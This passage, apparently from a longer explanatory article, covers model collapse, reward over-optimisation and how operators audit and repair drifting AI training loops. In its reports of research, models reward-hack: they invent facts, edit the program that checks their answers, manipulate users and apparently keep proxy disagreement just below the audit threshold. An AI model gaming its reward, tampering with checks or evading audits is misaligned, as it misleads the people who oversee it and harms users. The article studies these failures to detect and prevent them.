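if the data accumulate. With 10 inputs, 111 examples a round and a noise variance of 1, the first factor is 0.1. After 50 rounds the error is 5.0 with replacement but less than 0.165 with accumulation. The batch from round i makes up 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens the contrast, proving that the error diverges with probability one under replacement and that accumulation almost surely prevents this.

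When Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on text generated by its predecessor, the model got worse at predicting real text. The decline was minor when each round included a random 10% of the original text, but those runs also made twice as many passes over the data, so they don't establish that 10% is enough. The models generated text with beam search, which may have sped up the decline.

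Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models on simple children's stories. The models' error rose when generated stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the old ones. Error still rose, though more slowly, with equally large sets of purely generated stories, so the larger data set was not the whole reason. For a model that generates faces, accumulation only slowed the rise in error, and details such as glasses disappeared.

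Accumulating data protects against random noise much better than against errors in a shared direction. If every batch is biased by δ in the same direction, the batch from round i adds about δ/i to the total bias, which grows slowly but without limit because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … diverges. Fresh human labels are needed to stop this growth. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds a related problem in a linear model trained on a fixed mixture of real data and synthetic data with systematically wrong labels. Beyond some point, more data no longer reduces the error unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero.

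### When users choose which outputs survive

Many generated pictures reach future training sets only because somebody liked them. The image generator Midjourney offers four versions of a picture, the user picks one to enlarge, and the public data set JourneyDB collects the enlarged ones. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) shows that retraining on such choices works like training on a reward that nobody has defined. The average reward rises to its maximum, and the differences in reward between outputs vanish.

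Even a weak user preference can shift a model's output a long way when each new model is trained on the pictures users chose. Suppose half of an image model's landscapes are sunny and half are rainy. Users see two at a time, and when one is sunny and the other rainy, they choose the sunny one 60% of the time. If each new model reproduces the mix of chosen pictures, the sunny share rises to 55% after one round, 89% after ten and 95% after fourteen. If half of every training set instead consists of real pictures, evenly split between sun and rain, the sunny share settles at about 55%.

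The mathematical guarantee requires chosen outputs to make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of options users see. With four options, the limit is a quarter. If the data then has six real pictures for every chosen one, the proof implies that no kind of picture can become more than twice as common as in the real data.

In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues selected pictures by how confidently a classifier recognised them. The mix of categories became steadily less even because the classifier is more confident about some categories than others, although the rule doesn't explicitly favour any. The mix stayed roughly even when there were two real pictures for every selected one.

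Users' tastes can also move towards what the model shows them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with pictures in ten categories. Without real data, an initial preference for airplanes raised their share from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and an initial preference for cats raised the share of cats instead. With 90% real data, both runs stayed close to an even mix.

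The researchers then tried to keep four categories above 8% each, assuming that real pictures of those categories cost much more to collect.

| Real data in each round | Smallest of the four shares | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, evenly spread | 5.9% | 41,000 |
| 80%, evenly spread | 9.7% | 65,600 |
| 33%, chosen for the purpose | 8.4% | 44,043 |

Choosing the right real examples achieved the goal with two thirds as much real data as the 80% mixture. These results come from single runs, with simulated users whose tastes the researchers knew exactly.

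Real data are a weaker defence if some users choose pictures maliciously. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real data did not stop such users from steering the model.

### Why the proofs ask for so much

Proven thresholds can be much stricter than a loop needs in practice. Wei and colleagues prove that their loop has a single stable outcome if the share of synthetic data is small enough. At the strength of preference in their experiments, the condition allows less than one synthetic example in ten billion, but their loop was stable with one in ten.

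In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) calculate how much human data guarantees that a model stays close to the human distribution. Using a distance measure that gives more weight to rare outcomes, they find that the required ratio of human data is higher than earlier work implied. The ratio grows as the rarest outcome becomes rarer, which makes sense because rare cases disappear first.

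The paper's condition for stability is sufficient but not necessary. Take a model that learns its data exactly and samples without favouring likely outputs. If the rarest outcome has a probability of 1%, the formula requires about 20,000 human examples per synthetic one. But under the paper's own equation for the loop, any positive amount of human data returns this model to the human distribution. An operator would do better to test several ratios of human to synthetic data than to adopt a threshold from a proof.

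### Checking examples instead of adding them

Trusted information can also enter through a verifier that rejects bad outputs. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) first trained an image generator on only 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. In each round, a verifier kept the 10% of generated pictures that looked most real, and they retrained the generator on those pictures. After 40 rounds, the best version scored 21.17 on a measure of image quality where lower is better, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on 60,000 real pictures.

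The verifier in the best runs had trained on all 60,000 pictures, so the loop still depended on a large stock of real data. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or reversed. Yi and colleagues prove for linear regression that the model eventually converges to the verifier's own estimate. If that estimate is slightly off, filtering can help at first by removing noise, then do harm as the model takes on the verifier's bias. A stricter verifier with the same bias speeds up this convergence.

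Language models that learn from majority votes can benefit greatly from a small number of true answers. *TraPO* (2025) combines true answers on some questions with self-made rewards on the rest, and reports performance close to full supervision with 10% of the labelled data. The choice of questions also matters. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), supplying true answers for questions with harmful wrong votes substantially reduced collapse. That selection used the true answers to find the wrong votes, so an operator without those answers could only approximate it.

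### Assumptions that deployed systems break

Taori and Hashimoto's bound assumes that calibration error doesn't grow with the data set. They consider this reasonable for models that learn to reproduce labels. The assumption is less safe for a model trained to maximise a reward, because that training concentrates probability on a few outputs and can make the model less like a sampler.

The proof also assumes that the inputs stay the same. This is plausible for a photo service, since automatic tags probably have little effect on which pictures people take. But a recommender or a robot changes the inputs it receives next. The human labels must also cover the same mix of inputs as the model's labels. If people tag only the easy pictures, their labels do little to correct the model on the hard ones.

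Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024) analyse loops in which predictions change the data in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*. One of their examples is a model that forecasts house prices and later learns from sales that its forecasts influenced. They give conditions under which prediction errors either shrink to zero or spread without limit. Shrinking errors can look like a better model when buyers and sellers are simply following the forecasts.

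The most fragile assumption may be that human labels are free of model influence. People increasingly use AI to write and label things, and their work may then be recorded as human data. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 "human" labels in the earlier example really come from the model. The true split is then 500 human labels to 4,500 model labels, and the cap doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. Google researchers once watermarked their system's translations to keep them out of its future training data, but a watermark can't identify a person's own judgment that was influenced by a model.

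Labels that people actually write can also be biased, for instance if annotators have come to prefer the model's style. If these labels are biased by 0.03 in the same direction as the model, the cap rises from 0.10 to 0.13. More labels from the same people would reduce the model's contribution but not the annotators' 0.03.

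## How can an operator tell that the objective has drifted?

Human labels limit drift only under assumptions that a deployed loop may break, so an operator also needs a way to detect drift. The training curve can't reveal it because training is designed to raise the proxy signal, which can keep rising after the target has started to fall.

Testing the scorer on old data doesn't help much either. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studies simulated robots that search 256 proposals at a time for the one a learned scorer rates highest. One scorer for a drawer task was 88% accurate on held-out examples, but its ratings of the robot's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward. Another scorer had a correlation of just 0.08 on its labelled data but 0.66 on the proposals.

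### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true scores. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on preference labels from the large model, then optimised a language model against each proxy. The proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell.

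Their formulas use the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gain in true score is

R = d(α − βd)

when the system picks the answer with the highest proxy score out of n attempts, and

R = d(α − β log d)

under reinforcement learning. Roughly, α measures how much the true score gains from early optimisation, and β how quickly the model's exploitation of the proxy's errors eats into that gain. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first formula gives a peak of 1.0 at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 148 answers. At d = 3, or the best of about 22,000, the gain is down to 0.75.

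Independent bell-curve noise in the proxy would slow the rise in the true score but never reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy had trained on. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the true score fell.

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds it across training methods and model sizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the second formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, although another simple curve fits about as well.

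*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the amount of training data. If the proxy was trained on M comparisons and the KL divergence is K, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Optimising much beyond K = log M therefore risks exploiting the proxy for no further benefit. Ten times as many comparisons raise that limit by only 2.3.

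The true score doesn't always fall. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small models with a penalty for moving away from their starting point, and the true score levelled off. By the end, 41% to 66% of the rise in the proxy score was not matched by a rise in the true score. One proxy rewarded confident detail, and models trained on it made up facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in at least 97% of tests. An operator who waits for the average to drop could miss this.

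### How large an audit has to be

The most direct check is an audit, in which the operator gets trusted labels for a random sample of recent cases and compares them with the system's own labels. The trusted labels must never enter training, because the system could then learn to satisfy the auditor as well. When Wang and colleagues put the true score into part of the reward, they stopped treating it as a neutral measure and used separate judge models instead.

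Suppose 95% of the automatic labels used to be correct, and the share has fallen to 93%. The standard error, which describes how much an audit's result varies by chance, is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the accuracy and n the number of audited cases. The table shows the chance of noticing the fall if the operator raises an alarm whenever the result is more than two standard errors below 95%.

| Audited cases | Wrong labels expected at 95% | Wrong labels expected at 93% | Standard error at 95% | Chance of an alarm after the fall |
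|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 28 | 1.1 points | 44% |
| 1,600 | 80 | 112 | 0.5 points | 92% |

With 400 cases, the fall in accuracy is less than two standard errors and is more likely than not to go unnoticed. With 1,600, it is easy to detect. This assumes that the operator knows the old accuracy exactly. If the 95% came from an earlier audit of 1,600 cases, both results have sampling error, and the chance of detecting the fall drops to about two in three.

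Frequent checks make a false alarm more likely. A healthy system fails this test about 2.3% of the time, so over a year of weekly audits the chance of at least one false alarm is about 70%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however many times the operator checks. The rule raises an alarm when a cautiously low estimate of the average error rate since launch exceeds a cautiously high estimate of the original rate plus a chosen tolerance. However, an average since launch reacts slowly. If a system works well for 50 weeks and its error rate then rises by two percentage points, ten weeks later the average has risen by only a third of a point.

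A random sample can also contain too few of the cases that matter. If a chatbot manipulates 2% of its users, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment, a sample of 400 conversations will include about eight with manipulated users. Auditors should record what kind of error they find, since eight errors of the same kind are more worrying than eight unrelated ones.

### Combining the audit with the cheap labels

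An operator with 400 trusted labels may also have 100,000 automatic ones. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to use both to estimate the true average. The method takes the average automatic label over all cases and adds the average difference, trusted minus automatic, in the 400 cases with trusted labels.

Suppose an automatic judge approves 90% of 100,000 replies. In a random audit of 400, the judge approves 352 (88%) and an expert approves 332 (83%), a difference of 5 points. Subtracting that difference from 90% gives an estimate of 85% for all replies. The audit alone would have given 83%, but the judge approved a slightly smaller share of the audited replies than of all replies, and the method corrects for that.

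The combined estimate is also more precise than the audit alone. If the expert rejected 24 replies that the judge approved and approved four that the judge rejected, its standard error is 1.3 points, compared with 1.9 for the audit alone. The audit would need about 830 cases to match that. The advantage shrinks as the judge gets less accurate, and a very poor judge makes the estimate less precise than the audit alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the judge's verdicts by an adjustable weight. With a suitable weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from human labels alone.

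The judge can be biased as long as the audited cases are chosen at random. Suppose the judge overrates long replies by 40 points and is right on average about the others, and one reply in eight is long. The judge then overrates replies by 5 points on average. An audit of only short replies would miss this error and put quality at 90%, while an audit of only long replies would put it at 50%. The sample also has to cover cases that the system usually hides, such as code suggestions it decided not to show. An operator can audit some kinds of case more heavily, but only by giving every case a known chance of selection and weighting the results accordingly.

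### A hundred expert judgments at a time

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) built regular audits into training. One small model learned to write short stories, and another learned to plan experiments in AI alignment research. A copy of each model graded its work, while a stronger language model stood in for a human expert. Training on the copy's grades first raised the scores the stronger model gave and then lowered them, usually within a few hundred steps. The turning point varied from run to run, so an operator can't rely on the stopping point of an earlier run.

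In one version of the method, the expert scored about 100 randomly chosen outputs after every 50 training steps. If the average score had dropped by a standard deviation or more, training paused while the researchers collected new feedback and rewrote the grading instructions. For stories, this version achieved up to 35% of the improvement possible with the expert grading everything, with about one-fiftieth as many expert judgments. For research plans, it did no better than the original instructions.

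With a hundred judgments, an operator can detect a large drop, but not the two-point fall in the earlier example, because the standard error would be 2.2 points. Ye and Benton also reused the judgments from each check to improve the grader, so an operator who copied their method would need a separate audit.

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated a simpler rule, which stops a training run when the score on an outside evaluation falls twice in a row and keeps the best version. The rule caught 99% of the runs that were exploiting their reward and stopped only 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule that stops a run when the training loss levels off caught 38% and stopped 25%. Evaluating after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computing, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%.

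This rule suits quality that peaks and then falls, which is the pattern assumed in the simulation. If quality instead levels off, as Wang and colleagues found, noise alone would put three successive scores in descending order one time in six.

### Other warning signs

Operators also watch for signs that need few trusted labels or none.

Distance from the starting model is easy to calculate, but there is no single safe distance, because a harmless change can add a lot of it and a small, targeted change can transform the model's behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that, for the same gain, reinforcement learning moves a model much farther than picking the best of several answers. They also found that penalising distance had about the same effect on the true score as stopping early.

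When a model's outputs become less varied, it may be settling on one trick. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies, and the language model apologised so persistently that training collapsed. But outputs can stay varied despite a fault, as when a model invents different details about every nonexistent town. They can also become less varied because the model has learned the right answer and keeps giving it. Variety is worth tracking even when the reward is trustworthy, since Ye and Benton's models eventually collapsed when trained directly on the expert's scores.

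Disagreement between proxies can't reveal a bias they share, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that judges trained on related data may share biases. The two proxies that Wang and colleagues compared differed on invented details, but neither penalised a model for going along with a user's wrong answer, so comparing them would not have exposed that fault. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between models to decide when a deployed model needs retraining, and tested the method on hospital data. They designed it to detect changes in the incoming data, not a model that learns to exploit its judges.

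Delayed outcomes, such as a later repair to accepted code or a customer's return of a product, may arrive after newer versions have replaced the one that produced the output. If an operator waits a week to see whether code survives, a loop that releases a version every five hours will have released 33 more. These outcomes also cover only accepted outputs, because nobody repairs code that they rejected.

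A control group served by an older model helps to identify the cause of a decline. If both models do worse in the same audit, the world has probably changed. If only the new one does worse, retraining is the more likely cause. The comparison needs a trusted measure, because user ratings can favour the drifted model, as they did with GPT-4o. It can also miss a fault that the older model already has.

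The comparison can fail if the control model keeps learning from shared data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) gives the example of a test group that sees more recent posts. Its clicks on those posts enter the common training data, so the control group's recommender learns from them too. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) found evidence of this effect on a platform with millions of users. Training each model only on its own group's data prevents this, but leaves each model with less data. A frozen control also prevents it, but slowly goes out of date.

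### After an alarm

The operator should first stop retraining, because each further round adds data from a faulty system. The operator should then restore the last version that passed an audit, which may be many releases old. Cursor tests each new version of its coding agent before release, but slow drift can go undetected if each test compares a version only with the previous one. Restoring an old version is safer than trying to train the fault away, since Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse. However, restoring an old version does not undo any change in the users.

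How to repair the signal depends on what went wrong. Reweighting can correct for cases that the system showed too rarely, or reduce the influence of one reward among several, but it can't fix wrong labels.

Retraining the reward model on examples of the fault may correct wrong labels only temporarily. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) added about 15,000 pairs showing the fault to the original 30,000. Scores on an outside test again rose and then fell while the new reward kept climbing. In Ye and Benton's experiments, graders that learned only from the expert's scores failed within 200 steps of every update, but graders that also learned from the expert's written reasoning held up much better.

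Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into k stages, each with a fresh reward model, adds βd log k to the final true score. Going from one stage to two therefore adds as much as going from ten to twenty.

Another repair is to use trusted scores for part of the reward. Wang and colleagues audited some replies, replacing the proxy score with the true score and deducting points if the proxy had overrated the reply. When the audits were random, they kept the average penalty the same at every audit rate, so rarer audits carried larger penalties. The table shows how often judge models rated the trained model's replies above the starting model's.

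| Training reward | Replies preferred |
|---|---|
| Proxy alone | 66.6% |
| Random audits of 2% of replies, large penalties | 67.2% |
| Random audits of 20%, small penalties | 71.4% |
| Audits where two proxies disagreed | 73.1% |
| Penalty for length, no audits | 60.4% |
| Lower of two proxy scores, no audits | 61.4% |

Frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare ones with large penalties. Two common fixes did worse than no fix. Targeted audits did best overall but improved the result no more per audit than random ones. The share of replies they covered also grew during training, from a planned 5% to 8.2%, as the proxies disagreed more often. Weak evidence suggested that the model had learned to keep disagreement just below the level that triggered an audit.

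Before restarting, the operator can check whether the repaired reward still favours the known fault. *CriticHack* scores a robot's attempts before training and flags the reward if attempts on the wrong object earn more, on average, than the attempts they compete with. Across nine studies, the flagged rewards led to more wrong-object failures than the true reward did, and the unflagged ones did not. But this check covers only faults that are already known.

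### Why the old log can bring the fault back

Repairing the reward does not remove the drifted system's outputs from the stored training data. Filtering the data by the old proxy would keep the worst examples, because those are the ones it wrongly scored highly.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) show in *Countdown-Code* that a few bad training examples can prepare a model to exploit loopholes that remain in its reward. They collected about 16,000 solutions to number puzzles from another model, which could also edit the program that checked its answers. They kept the 15,599 that passed, of which about 1.2%, or fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. They trained several models on this set, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for passing the check. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles, but it did not learn to cheat when it skipped the first stage. A Llama model of similar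 size did not learn to cheat either way. The reward still had the loophole, so the experiment doesn't show that cheating would return after a complete repair.

A harmless fault at OpenAI came back in a later model. A reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured metaphors about goblins and other creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality wrote only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, even though it never had the "Nerdy" personality.

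Relabelling the log correctly may not be enough. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout) describes a model that became more prone to reward hacking after training on data in which every outcome was labelled correctly. It is safer to exclude from training everything the system produced after its last clean audit, including data from before the alarm. The operator loses recent data this way, and can do it only if the log records which version of the system produced each example.
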